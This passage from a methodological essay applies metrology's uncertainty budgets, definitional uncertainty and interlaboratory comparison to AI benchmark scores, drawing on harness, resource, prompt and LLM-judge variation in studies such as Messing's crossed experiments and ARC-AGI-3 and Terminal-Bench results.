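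Even 0.3 percent is more than it seems, because the total includes all the variation between easy and hard tasks. The variance of a right-or-wrong result is at most 0.25, so the standard deviation between harnesses could be as large as

√(0.003 × 0.25) = 0.027

or 2.7 points. On 642 tasks the item-sampling standard error is at most 2.0 points. A harness effect that looks negligible as a share of the variance could therefore still be the larger component in an uncertainty budget. For the model, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of up to 8.2 points.

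An average score can also hide a harness's effect. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a harness can change which tasks an agent solves without improving the overall score, and that the size of the effect depends on the benchmark. The largest gaps between harnesses seem to arise when one lacks something the model needs, such as a memory of its reasoning or programming tools. Differences among good coding harnesses are probably much smaller.

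### Memory, time limits and providers

The machine an agent runs on can affect its score even if the agent's software stays the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6 percent of tasks were failing because of errors mostly unrelated to the model. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system enforced these amounts as strict limits and shut down a task as soon as it used more memory, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses.

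Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks with six resource settings, from the strict limit to no limit. Crashes fell from 5.8 percent of tasks with the strict limit to 2.1 percent with three times the recommended resources and 0.5 percent with no limit. The score stayed within the noise up to three times the recommended resources, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Between that setting and no limit, the score rose by almost 4 points, although crashes fell by only 1.6 percentage points. The total difference in score between the strict limit and no limit was 6 points.

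The extra resources made new approaches possible. In a task that involves fitting a Bayesian network, some models begin by installing many Python packages. With little memory, the installation fails before the agent has written any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory, so the memory limit affects both the scores and which models do well.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, which needs fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and raising the memory to five times the baseline improved the score by 1.54 points. Staff also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, perhaps because of traffic on the company's servers, but they did not measure this. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on such leaderboards unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

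The limit on a model's output can also affect its score. In the runs for Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, and sometimes exceeded its maximum output. Terminal-Bench's maintainers had not turned on a setting that allows longer output, and they think it might have helped.

Evaluators of open models also have to choose which company runs the model. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, keeping everything else constant, and results differed between providers for every model. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, and others returned empty or incomplete answers. For one model, Amazon's service did not receive the reasoning-effort setting correctly, so all three effort levels performed the same. Epoch AI describes the provider as the biggest factor in the variance of results,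 but earlier in the same article it says the harness has the biggest impact. Both claims may be right for different tests, since GPQA Diamond needs hardly any harness.

### When a difference is an error

Many of these differences are simply faults. If a provider cuts an answer short or a brief spike in memory use ends a task, the result gives no information about the model. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two harnesses used a different version of Node from the grader's, which crashed the grader in 13 trials. Under JCGM's rules, an evaluator should repair such faults and rerun the affected items, as with a bug in a scoring script.

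By contrast, both harnesses used to score GPT-6.2 Astra worked properly. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that the harnesses "answer different evaluation questions" and labels the results separately. In metrology's terms, they measure two different measurands. In Anthropic's experiment, additional memory up to about three times the recommended resources mainly corrected a fault by preventing spurious crashes. Above that, it changed the measurand by making the test easier.

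When a publisher gives a score for "GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3" without naming the harness, the score has definitional uncertainty, the component of measurement uncertainty that JCGM attributes to the finite amount of detail in a measurand's definition. Every measurand has some definitional uncertainty, because a complete description would require an infinite amount of information.

JCGM explains the idea with a sheet of material whose thickness a laboratory has to measure at a given temperature. The laboratory measures the sheet with a micrometer at one place and corrects the reading for temperature and pressure. At another place, the sheet would have been slightly thicker or thinner. Both values are right because the definition did not say where to measure. The laboratory can estimate this uncertainty by measuring at several places with the same method and instruments and calculating the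 variance.

A better micrometer would not reduce definitional uncertainty, so this is the practical minimum for the measurement's uncertainty. The only way to get below it is to define the measurand more completely, for example as the thickness at the centre of the sheet. This creates a new measurand with its own definitional uncertainty, so the minimum depends on how the measurand is defined, for a benchmark as well as for a sheet.

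An unnamed harness is like an unspecified place on the sheet. If a reader knows that a score came from one of ARC Prize's two harnesses and considers both equally likely, the standard uncertainty is half the gap between the two scores:

(100 − 70.3)/2 = 14.9 points

More games or more runs would leave this figure unchanged, but naming the harness removes it at once.

### Three things a score could measure

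The amount of variation between harnesses that belongs in the uncertainty depends on the measurand, the quantity the publisher claims to have measured. At least three choices of measurand are reasonable.

| Measurand | Harnesses that fit the definition | What the two scores mean for GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Score under one fixed harness | Only the named one | Two separate results, both correct |
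| Best score the model can be brought to | Any that the rules allow | The maximum of 100 percent; the standard harness alone would have shown only that it was at least about 70 |
| Ability on the work the benchmark stands for | Those that people would use for this work | Two examples from a wide range, on games that may not resemble the work |

If the measurand is the score under one fixed harness, variation between harnesses is irrelevant. The uncertainty budget then needs only the sampling, grading and run components, plus whatever the description still leaves open. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page takes this approach, reporting results for combinations of a model and an agent. This measurand suits a company buying the combination as a product. It can also suit a comparison of models, for which Epoch AI usually considers a standardised harness sufficient, but the result may depend on the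 harness chosen. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra leads GPT-6.2 Sol by 15.4 points with the standard harness and by 1.8 with the adapter.

The best attainable score is probably the right measurand for a safety threshold, since anyone who wants to misuse a model can choose the harness. Apart from noise, any bias from an ordinary harness is downward, but nobody knows its size until someone finds a better harness. In early July, a reader who saw GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 13.3 percent on the public games could not have known that 38.3 percent was possible, and even that may not be the limit. A symmetrical ± describes this one-sided error badly, so it would be better to report "at least 38 percent" and list what the evaluator tried.

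The definition also has to state which harnesses are allowed. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet told OpenAI that general settings available to all users are acceptable but harnesses made for the benchmark are not. ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model run code, and the model wrote its own maze solvers and search programs. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

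ARC Prize's policy also limits spending to $10,000 per run, but its results for GPT-6 Astra include a run that cost $49,791. The best score for under $10,000 could be quite different from the best score at any price. Trying many harnesses and publishing the highest score also inflates the result, as testing many private variants does on a leaderboard, unless the evaluator chooses the harness using separate items.

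Most readers care about the third measurand, ability on the work the benchmark represents. For evaluating the model itself, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends testing the same models with several harnesses and reporting how much the conclusions change. The variation between harnesses then enters the uncertainty budget as a standard uncertainty, and averaging over several harnesses reduces it, as with prompts.

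The harness is only one component of the uncertainty budget. JCGM distinguishes the measurand from the realized quantity, which is what the laboratory actually measured, and expects a correction for the difference. In programming, the 24-point gap that METR found between automatic tests and project maintainers can serve as an estimate of this correction. The gap is far larger than most of the controlled harness effects. Few benchmarks have a comparable estimate, so for most of them this part of the budget would have to rest on judgment.

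### What more detail buys

A publisher can reduce definitional uncertainty by specifying more settings, as Anthropic's figures for Terminal-Bench 2.0 show for memory and processing power. The standard uncertainties are based on the assumption that every score within the range is equally likely.

| What the definition says about resources | Range of scores, in points | Standard uncertainty, in points |
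|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 1.7 |
| One to three times the recommended amount | 2 | 0.6 |
| Exactly three times the recommended amount | 0 | 0 |

The last row has the smallest uncertainty because it covers the most narrowly defined case. A reader who wants to know how the agent will do on a machine of unknown size still faces the full range, and must now include the 1.7 points in their own estimate. The detailed definition makes the published result more precise but gives this reader no more information. It does help other evaluators, who can now try to reproduce the score, and readers whose machines match the definition.

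If a definition names the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness but omits the reasoning effort, it covers six GPT-6 Astra scores with a standard deviation of 17 points. With the adapter, the standard deviation is only 1 point, so the same omission matters much less. This agrees with JCGM's rule that a definition needs only as much detail as the required accuracy demands, but an evaluator has to vary a setting at least once to find out whether it matters.

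Evaluators can also choose test conditions that make scores less sensitive to the details of the setup. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the maintainers followed Anthropic's method of first running the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then looking for reasonable limits that did not affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach, so a small difference between two laboratories' machines should have little effect on the score.

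A test with generous limits also answers a somewhat narrower question, because it favours agents that use heavy tools and gives little credit for efficiency. Anthropic regards both kinds of test as legitimate, provided that the publisher states which one it ran. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* shows that two harnesses can produce similar scores while one uses twice as many tokens, so publishers should also report token use.

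Terminal-Bench's new version numbers show some changes of measurand. A change in the first number, such as from 3.0 to 4.0, means the tasks, prompts, tools or resources have changed and evaluators must run the models again. A change in the second number means only the grading has changed, so evaluators can regrade the old answers. After a change in the third number, existing results remain valid. Version 4.0 removed eight tasks, two of them because all the latest models solved them every time, and fixed 19 others. A lower score on 4.0 than on 3.0 would therefore not be evidence that a model had got worse.

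### Whether there is a quantity to measure

One may object that AI benchmarks do not define what they measure well enough for metrology's norms to apply. Clause 1.2 of JCGM's guide confines it mainly to well-defined quantities, and under clause 3.1.3 the definition should be complete enough that the value is unique for all practical purposes. A benchmark score that can be 70 or 100 does not meet that condition. On this view, an uncertainty budget for "the ability of GPT-6.2 Astra" would put a precise-looking range on something that has no single value. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that metrology may suit signals from hardware, while the measurement of AI behaviour may have more in common with psychometrics, the measurement of psychological traits.

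Physical measurement has the same difficulty, though. *Titanic overconfidence* (2026), a paper on measurement in chip manufacturing, asks whether the width of a line on a chip means the width at the top, at the bottom or some kind of average. Different instruments measure different versions of the width, and a vague definition allows a range of correct values. Metrologists still measure line widths, and when national institutes compare their results, they first try to agree on a definition, then correct for the difference between that definition and what each institute measured.

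In a note to clause 3.1.3, the guide also says that an incomplete definition can cause an uncertainty so large that the laboratory must include it in the result. Annex D acknowledges that a sufficiently detailed definition is not always practicable and that a poor one can make laboratories disagree about what is supposedly the same quantity. A publisher whose benchmark is vaguely defined therefore still needs an uncertainty budget, with an added entry for the vague definition.

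Where the effect is large, a better solution is to report how the result depends on the setting instead of giving a single value, as clause 1.2 allows. ARC Prize's table for GPT-6 Astra does almost exactly this, with 12 scores for two harnesses and six levels of effort. The table is far more useful than an average of 71.5 percent with a standard uncertainty of about 30 points, which doesn't match the model's performance under any of the 12 conditions. To satisfy the guide, the table would mainly need to add an uncertainty for each score.

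The reply is weaker for the third measurand. JCGM's method for the sheet works because anyone can list the places on it and measure at a few of them. Nobody has a list of all the harnesses and tasks that make up "software engineering", so even a careful estimate of the definitional uncertainty will depend on which ones the evaluator thought of. People may also disagree about the concept itself. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes the steps from a loose background concept, such as mathematical ability, to a precise version of it, then to a test and a score. It cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which more than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of what they measured, or none.

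One person may use "mathematical ability" to mean proving theorems, and another to mean calculating quickly. The gap between a model's scores on the two is not an uncertainty, because the scores measure different quantities. Averaging them and widening the interval would hide the disagreement about meaning. The publisher has to choose one meaning and state it before an uncertainty budget can describe how well the test measured it. This part of the objection stands, but it applies equally to a score published without an uncertainty as a measure of mathematical ability.

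## Experiments that vary several factors at once, and a worked uncertainty budget

An experiment that varies only the prompt, or only the judge, doesn't show how the two effects combine. A judge may be lenient only on certain items, or only with certain instructions. In a crossed experiment, the evaluator tests every combination of the factors. With five prompts and three judges, each item gets 15 grades, compared with seven if the evaluator changes one factor at a time from a common starting point.

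The results allow the evaluator to split the variance into components. For a test with N items, V prompts and M judges, a shortened form of Messing's formula for the uncertainty of the average score is

u² = v(items)/N + v(prompts)/V + v(judges)/M + v(items × judges)/(N × M) + v(prompts × judges)/(V × M) + …

Each v is the variance from one source. For example, v(items × judges) is the variance from judges disagreeing about particular items, beyond some judges being stricter overall. The full formula also has terms for temperature and repeated runs. The usual error bar covers only the terms divided by N, because only those add to the scatter between items.

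### Messing's three experiments

Messing ran crossed experiments on a safety test, a knowledge test and a set of ideology ratings. Each experiment used five prompts and three temperatures, with eight repetitions of every combination.

For the safety test, four models answered 36 prompts from AILuminate, producing 141 usable answers. Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) decided whether each answer was safe. In the ideology experiment, the same judges rated 150 answers from 1 to 5 on how conservative they were. The knowledge test used 200 MMLU questions with an answer key, so it had no judge, and the third factor was the model being tested.

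Messing calculated the usual 95 percent interval for each of the 45 combinations of prompt, temperature and judge (or tested model), and checked whether it contained the average over all the combinations or, for MMLU, the average for the same model.

| | Safety | MMLU | Ideology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 141 | 200 | 150 |
| Model calls | 50,760 | 72,000 | 54,000 |
| Usual standard error too small by | 43% | 57% | 41% |
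| Coverage of the usual interval | 80% | 93% | 49% |
| Coverage of an interval with all components | 93% | 93% | 93% |

A standard error that is 43 percent too small must be multiplied by 1.75 to correct it. Messing has since revised the analysis and now estimates that the standard errors for safety and ideology are 53 to 70 percent too small, so they must be multiplied by 2.1 to 3.3. The newer formula includes a term for generalising to other judges, which probably explains part of the increase. The headline figures no longer include MMLU.

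### Why the MMLU figure doesn't apply to a single model

In the MMLU column, the usual interval did as well as the corrected one, even though the usual standard error was supposedly less than half the right size. One reason is that the corrected interval also covers the choice of model. That makes sense for a claim about language models in general, but not for a claim about one model, such as that GPT-4o scored 85 percent.

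The second reason is that the fifth prompt mistakenly left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses ran past the length limit and were cut off. Messing drops this prompt in the revised paper, and prompt effects account for 2.7 percent of the variance of the average score. Counting the cut-off answers as wrong would raise that to 70 percent. The earlier figure of 57 percent came from all five prompts, so the faulty one probably accounts for much of it.

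With the four sound prompts, accuracy ranged from 83.9 to 85.3 percent. Dividing this spread of 1.4 points by 2.06, the multiplier for four prompts, gives a standard uncertainty of 0.7 points. The item-sampling standard error for 200 questions is 2.6 points, and adding the prompt component raises it by only about 4 percent. But on the full test of 14,042 questions, the item-sampling standard error is 0.3 points, and adding the prompt component would make it about 2.4 times as large. These accuracies are averages over three models, so they may not show when a wording suits one model and not another.

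### What the other coverage figures rest on

Coverage of 80 percent on the safety test means that 36 of the 45 intervals contained the target. For ideology, 22 of 45 did. The 45 intervals are far from independent, because each of the three judges contributed 15. If one judge were much stricter than the others, all 15 of that judge's intervals could miss the target, which would reduce coverage to 67 percent even if the other 30 contained it. With a different panel of three, the figures could easily have been 60 or 95 percent.

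Coverage of the usual interval would have been lower if each combination had graded new items. Because every combination graded the same items, chance in the choice of items caused no error, but the interval still allows for it. The extra width helped cover the effects of the judge and the prompt.

Both experiments pooled answers from four models and estimated the average for the whole pool, not the score of any one model. The results are evidence about how much judges matter on subjective tests of about 150 items, but the exact percentages do not apply to a particular model's safety score. Of the three coverage figures, only the 93 percent for MMLU is about individual models.

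The prompts were also very similar. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the alternatives by rephrasing an original instruction, keeping the task and answer format the same. Messing found that prompt wording alone contributed less than half a percent of the variance on the safety test. He acknowledges that independently written prompts might differ more.

A larger experiment on votes from Chatbot Arena supports the general pattern. Three judges scored 4,676 pairs of answers with five prompts. With one judge and one prompt, the usual interval had reasonable coverage at 100 matches, but coverage fell to 78 percent at 2,000. The target was again the panel's average, so the experiment did not test whether the judges agreed with people. Coverage fell much further in Messing's simulations, to 5 percent in one case. But in an early version of the simulations, Messing had enlarged the judge and temperature effects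 to make the pattern easier to see, so that figure is not an estimate for any real test.

### Why shares of variance are hard to compare

In the ideology experiment, differences in the judges' general strictness accounted for only 1.7 percent of the variance of a single rating. On the five-point scale, that is a standard deviation of about 0.14 points, which is larger than the item-sampling standard error of about 0.085 for 150 items. Adding more items would reduce only the item-sampling error.

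For this reason, the same source can account for very different shares of the variance of one grade and the variance of the average. On the safety test, Messing first reported that disagreement about particular items accounted for 44 percent of the variance of single grades. The revised paper gives shares of the variance of the average. There, the same disagreement accounts for 16.7 percent, and the judges' general strictness is the largest component at 43.8 percent. The judge-related terms together make up 73 percent, or between 68 and 83 percent if any one judge is left out.

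*CyclicJudge* (2026) found the same thing on MT-Bench. Differences between questions were the largest source of variance in single grades, but the judge's general offset accounted for more than 94 percent of the variance in the benchmark score.

The choice of scale also affects the results. When Messing analysed the safety grades as log-odds instead of probabilities, the share from disagreement about items rose from 44 to 87 percent, because small differences near 0 or 100 percent become large on that scale. In the ideology experiment, judge-related terms made up 14.5 percent of the variance when the judges gave ratings, but 49.7 percent when they compared two answers at a time.

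Messing left these comparisons out of the coverage results, with good reason. One judge preferred the first answer in 5 to 15 percent of cases, another in 22 to 34 percent and the third in 55 to 71 percent. The average of 34 percent describes none of them, and even an interval that included all the components contained that average only 31 percent of the time. Anand's judges, by contrast, agreed far more when they compared answers than when they graded them one by one. The results may differ because the judges were asked different questions, and it is probably easier to agree on which answer is better than on an answer's politics.

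Newer judges don't necessarily agree more. Messing had three panels grade the same 24 safety items. Disagreement about particular items made up 24 percent of the variance for the original panel and 61 percent for a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. With so few items, the exact figures mean little, but they don't suggest that stronger models will eliminate the disagreement.

### Crossed experiments with harnesses

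A standard deviation in points is more useful for an uncertainty budget than a share. A reader can calculate this standard deviation for the harness from several 2026 experiments.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks that earn partial credit. GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 66.5 and 73.1 points, depending on the harness. One small model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored between 25.9 and 65.1, partly because it had trouble with some harnesses' tools. For the other nine models, the published scores give a standard deviation between harnesses of 2.4 points. Including Qwen would raise it to 5.5. Each combination ran only once, so part of the 2.4 points is variation between runs.

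The scores of the three models in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* also give 2.4 points, but nearly all of that comes from one model, Inkling. Its scores with the best and worst of three harnesses were 7.5 points apart, compared with 0.9 for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3.

Messing reanalysed 22,198 trials from Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which 17 models worked in up to six harnesses. The standard deviation of the model × harness term, which measures how much a harness favours particular models, was 3.5 points. *MedicalHarness* tested five open models in five harnesses, with three runs of each of 107 medical tasks, and attributed about a quarter of the variance in its scores to the harness and its interaction with the model. For the nine models in *Harness-Bench*, the share was 29 percent.

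The effect of the harness can look larger when only two are compared. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro of 45.9 percent with a standardised harness and 55.4 percent with Claude Code. For a reader who doesn't know which of the two harnesses produced a score, the standard uncertainty is 4.8 points.

### A budget for one score

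Suppose a developer reports that a model scored 70 percent on 500 right-or-wrong items, based on one run with one prompt, one grader and one harness. The item component of the uncertainty comes from the usual formula and includes run variance. The figures below for prompt, grader and harness are assumptions, chosen to show how the calculation works.

| Component | Basis | Standard uncertainty, in points |
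|---|---|---|
| Items | √(0.7 × 0.3/500) | 2.05 |
| Prompt | Assumed | 1.5 |
| Grader | Assumed | 1.5 |
| Harness | Assumed | 2.5 |
| Combined standard uncertainty | Square root of the sum of squares | 3.9 |

With a coverage factor of 2, the developer would report 70 ± 7.7. The combined uncertainty is 1.9 times the item component, so the usual 95 percent interval of ±4.0, which is based on that component alone, would contain the right value only about 70 percent of the time.

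With 5,000 items instead of 500, the item component falls to 0.65 points, but the combined uncertainty falls only to 3.3 points. The combined uncertainty is then 5.2 times the item component, and the usual interval's coverage is about 30 percent.

The budget also shows which component is worth working on. Eliminating the prompt component would reduce the combined uncertainty from 3.9 to 3.6 points, while eliminating the harness component would reduce it to 2.9. The publisher can eliminate the harness component just by narrowing the claim to "accuracy with this harness".

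### Replacing the assumptions with measurements

No single set of inputs fits every kind of test. The next table uses the same 70 percent score on 500 items, with measured values where they exist.

| Standard uncertainty, in points | Multiple choice with an answer key | Coding agent graded by tests | Open answers graded by one judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| Prompt | 0.7 | Included in harness | 0.7 |
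| Grader | 0.3 | 1.5 (assumed) | 2.9 to 7.9 |
| Harness | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Combined | 2.2 | 3.5 | 3.6 to 8.2 |
| Ratio to the item component | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.8 to 4.0 |
| Ratio with 5,000 items | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 to 12 |

The prompt figure comes from Messing's four sound MMLU prompts. The answer-key figure is the uncertainty that remains after the evaluator has corrected the score. On the medical test described earlier, removing questions with faulty keys raised scores by two to three points. If every correction in that range is equally likely, the standard uncertainty is 0.5/√3, or about 0.3 points.

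The judge figures come from Anand. With one judge and unlimited items, the difference between two systems would still have to reach 0.40 to 1.09 points on a scale from 0 to 5, depending on the benchmark, to be significant. Dividing these thresholds by 1.96√2 and converting to a 100-point scale gives standard uncertainties of 2.9 to 7.9 points. These figures are too high for current judges, because the panel included a deliberately weak one. They also cover only a judge's preference for particular systems, not its general strictness.

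There is no good measurement of how much uncertainty the tests that grade coding agents add to a score. Audits have counted faulty tasks, but they do not show how much a given model's score would change if those tasks were repaired.

The coding agent's budget has no separate row for the prompt because each harness supplies its own system prompt, so changing the harness also changes the prompt. Messing handles this by counting harnesses as prompt variants. An evaluator who took the prompt and harness components from two separate studies could easily count the same effect twice. The first budget, which has a row for each, avoids this only if the harness figure comes from an experiment that kept the prompt fixed.

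All these inputs also come from other models and other tests. In a simulation, Messing used variance components estimated from one kind of model to predict the uncertainty for another kind. The predictions were off by 55 to 59 percent in one direction and by 127 to 154 percent in the other, although they were usually good enough to identify the right component to work on. Many of the estimates rest on few cases, and a standard deviation calculated from three judges is uncertain by about half.

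Errors of that size have a limited effect on the total because the components combine as squares. In the first budget, halving the harness component gives a total of 3.2 points, and increasing it by half gives 4.8. Both are well above the 2.05 given by the usual formula. The evidence is good enough to rule out entering a missing component as zero, even where it can't show whether the right value is 1.5 or 3.

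### What cancels when two models are compared

When an evaluator tests two models under one setup, only the part of each component that is specific to the model remains in the difference, and it enters once for each model. If that part is a share s of the component's variance, then

contribution to the difference = √(2s) × contribution to one score

If s = 0, the component cancels completely in the difference. If half of the variance is specific to the model, the component contributes as much standard uncertainty to the difference as to a single score. If all of the variance is specific to the model, it contributes 1.4 times as much.

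*Harness-Bench* gives an estimate of s for the harness. With Qwen excluded, about 68 percent of the variance between harnesses is specific to the model, although this again includes some run variance. The table below uses an assumed value of 50 percent for the prompt and the grader. For the items, it uses Wang's finding that the standard error of the difference between two similar models' scores is about the same as the standard error of one score.

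| Standard uncertainty, in points | One score | Difference, same setup | Difference, same items but separate setups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| Prompt | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Grader | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Harness | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Combined | 3.9 | 4.1 | 5.1 |

Using the same setup for both models helps, but probably less than many people assume. The 95 percent interval for the difference is about ±8 points, compared with ±4 from an ordinary paired calculation. Only the item row of the budget is needed for the narrower claim that one model is better than the other with this particular prompt, grader and harness.

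*SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports results for models run with three different harnesses. GLM-5.3 led Inkling by 5.7, 4.8 and 12.5 points, depending on the harness. Each comparison used the same tasks and the same harness for both models, but the lead still more than doubled from one harness to another. Kimi K3 was ahead of GLM-5.3 with two of the harnesses and slightly behind with the other.

In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, changing the harness tripled Claude Sonnet 4.6's lead over Claude Haiku 4.5 on the τ-bench customer-service tasks. The lead grew only from one task out of 15 to three, so this is weaker evidence than the tripling suggests.

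The published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0 cover only repeated runs, and in Messing's reanalysis they separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. After Messing added uncertainty from the choice of tasks and 3.5 points of model-specific harness variation, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. The harness term alone contributes √2 × 3.5, or 4.9 points, to the standard uncertainty of the score gap between two models. That term applies only when the question is which model is better across harnesses in general.

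When an evaluator compares a score with a fixed limit, such as the threshold for a safety grade, no errors cancel. A lenient judge then shifts the result by the full amount of its bias, so the first column applies.

### The cost of measuring more components

Crossed experiments can require many calls, because the numbers of levels of each factor are multiplied together. For the safety test, Messing compared 360 possible designs. The simplest design grades each of the 141 answers once, with one prompt and one judge. Using three prompts and three judges takes nine times as many calls, or 1,269, and cuts the standard error by 49 percent. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions takes 120 times as many calls as the simplest design, but cuts the standard error by only about 5 percent more.

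With the same budget, grading fewer answers with more judges reduced the projected standard error by 9 percent. On MMLU, where the questions contributed most to the error, the best use of extra calls was to add questions until none were left, then vary the prompt. Repeating each question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large for the same number of calls.

A small pilot can show which factors contribute most of the variance before anyone pays for the full test. For the ideology ratings, Messing took a subset with 30 items, three prompts and five repetitions, which would have cost $16 compared with $75 for the whole experiment. When judges compared pairs of answers, the pilot predicted the variance of the full design to within 6 percent. For ratings from 1 to 5, its estimate was 25.5 percent too low, which makes the standard error about 14 percent too small. It ranked the variance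 components correctly in both cases. The pilot data were part of the full data set, so a separate pilot would probably predict somewhat less accurately.

A pilot provides the missing entries in the uncertainty budget, but the score becomes more precise only if the evaluator averages over several judges or prompts in the actual test.

Judges are the cheapest factor to vary, because the evaluator can save the model's answers and have other judges grade them later, while a new prompt or harness requires new runs. The *Harness-Bench* runs with the eight models that had API prices averaged about 25 cents per task and cost roughly $4,000 in total, which a developer or a funded institute can afford. One ARC-AGI-3 run with the standard harness cost $24,200, so testing seven harnesses would cost well over $100,000 for a single model. Evaluators are therefore least likely to measure the uncertainty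 from the harness, which is often the largest component for agents. For expensive tests, they could run a few harnesses on a random subset of the tasks and enter the result as a rough standard uncertainty.

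## When different evaluators measure the same thing

An uncertainty budget contains only the effects somebody thought of. To check for important omissions, metrologists hold interlaboratory comparisons, in which several laboratories measure the same object and see whether their results differ by more than the stated uncertainties allow. The same check works for AI scores when two evaluators have tested the same model on the same benchmark.

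### How laboratories test their uncertainties

Suppose two laboratories report results x₁ and x₂ with standard uncertainties u₁ and u₂. If their errors are independent, the difference in units of its own uncertainty is

z = |x₁ − x₂|/√(u₁² + u₂²)

If both uncertainties are right and the errors are normally distributed, z exceeds 2 in about 5 percent of comparisons and 3 in about 0.3 percent.

With N laboratories, one first calculates a weighted mean m, in which each result has the weight 1/u², and then adds up the squared deviations:

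χ² = (x₁ − m)²/u₁² + (x₂ − m)²/u₂² + …

The Birge ratio is √(χ²/(N − 1)). It should be close to 1. A ratio of 2 means that the results scatter about twice as widely as the stated uncertainties imply. With only three laboratories, chance alone can easily produce a ratio of up to about 1.7.

*Titanic overconfidence*, the 2026 paper on chip manufacturing, provides data for an example. Three methods measured the width of the same kind of line on a chip, with these 95 percent intervals:

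- transmission electron microscopy: 12.9 ± 0.3 nanometres
- scanning electron microscopy: 13.4 ± 0.2 nanometres
- X-ray scattering: 12.6 ± 0.3 nanometres

Halving the intervals gives standard uncertainties of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.15. The weighted mean is 13.1, χ² is 21.9 and the Birge ratio is 3.3, so at least one of the methods has an error that its uncertainty budget does not cover.

The paper estimates this dark uncertainty, a term from chemical analysis, as an extra standard deviation of 0.5 nanometres between methods. That is more than three times the largest stated standard uncertainty. Including it gives a combined result of 13.0 ± 0.8 nanometres. Averaging the three results as if they agreed would give an uncertainty of about ±0.15 nanometres, which would seem to meet the industry's 2028 target of ±0.17.

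Comparing three results can reveal dark uncertainty but cannot measure it well. The 95 percent interval for the estimate of 0.5 nanometres runs from 0.2 to 1.3. Passing a standard consistency test is also weak evidence that no uncertainty is missing. According to the paper, an extra 0.25 nanometres in each standard uncertainty would be enough to pass, although this would cover only a quarter of the missing variance.

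### Metrology's own record

Thompson and Ellison (2011), in *Dark uncertainty*, found that the uncertainties chemists calculated by JCGM's approach tended to be substantially smaller than the actual scatter between laboratories. Their 2012 brief of the same title gives the example of laboratories that measured the lead in a sample of tuna. The reported uncertainties implied that the results would have a standard deviation of 0.031 parts per million. Even after discounting outliers, the observed figure was 0.122, about four times as large.

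The brief also cites a study of chemical measurements in which the scatter between laboratories was typically 1.5 to 2 times the uncertainty calculated from individual components. One reason is that the largest effects, such as the loss of pesticide during extraction from food, are often the hardest to quantify. Laboratories also tend to check their precision on specially prepared samples that are more uniform than ordinary ones, and may worry that customers will prefer a competitor with a smaller stated uncertainty. Laboratories that had based their uncertainty on repeatability were by far the most likely to have errors much larger than their stated uncertainty. An AI developer makes the same mistake when its error bar covers only the variance between runs.

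Physicists have a similar record. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) compared 306 old estimates of particle properties with later values and found that about 21 of them (7 percent) had missed by more than their 98 percent intervals allowed, where six would be expected. Estimates of several fundamental constants did worse. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, extended the method to more data from nuclear and particle physics, using only cases in which the new uncertainty was at most a quarter of the old one. Large errors were again far more common than a normal distribution predicts. Errors in the measured neutron lifetime shrank over the years, but so did the stated uncertainties, and physicists remained as overconfident as before.

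The largest of these studies, *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2018), covers about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. Each quantity had at least five measurements with stated uncertainties. Bailey calculated z for every pair of measurements of the same quantity.

| Field | Pairs with z above 2 | Pairs with z above 5 | z that 95% of pairs stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlaboratory comparisons | 35% | 12% | 9.0 |
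| Comparisons of key standards by national laboratories | 23% | 6.2% | 5.7 |
| Fundamental constants | 22% | 7.8% | 7.2 |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Expected from a normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 1.96 |

These figures include blunders, which JCGM does not expect an uncertainty to cover. In one comparison, a laboratory reported a radioactivity of 139,352 ± 0.82 becquerels per kilogram for water whose true value was about 31. But careful laboratories can also be badly wrong. In 1996 Germany's national institute published a value for Newton's gravitational constant that was 50 standard uncertainties away from the accepted one, and it took eight years to find the cause. Bailey concludes that researchers usually judge the scale of their uncertainties fairly well, but large errors occur much too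 often.

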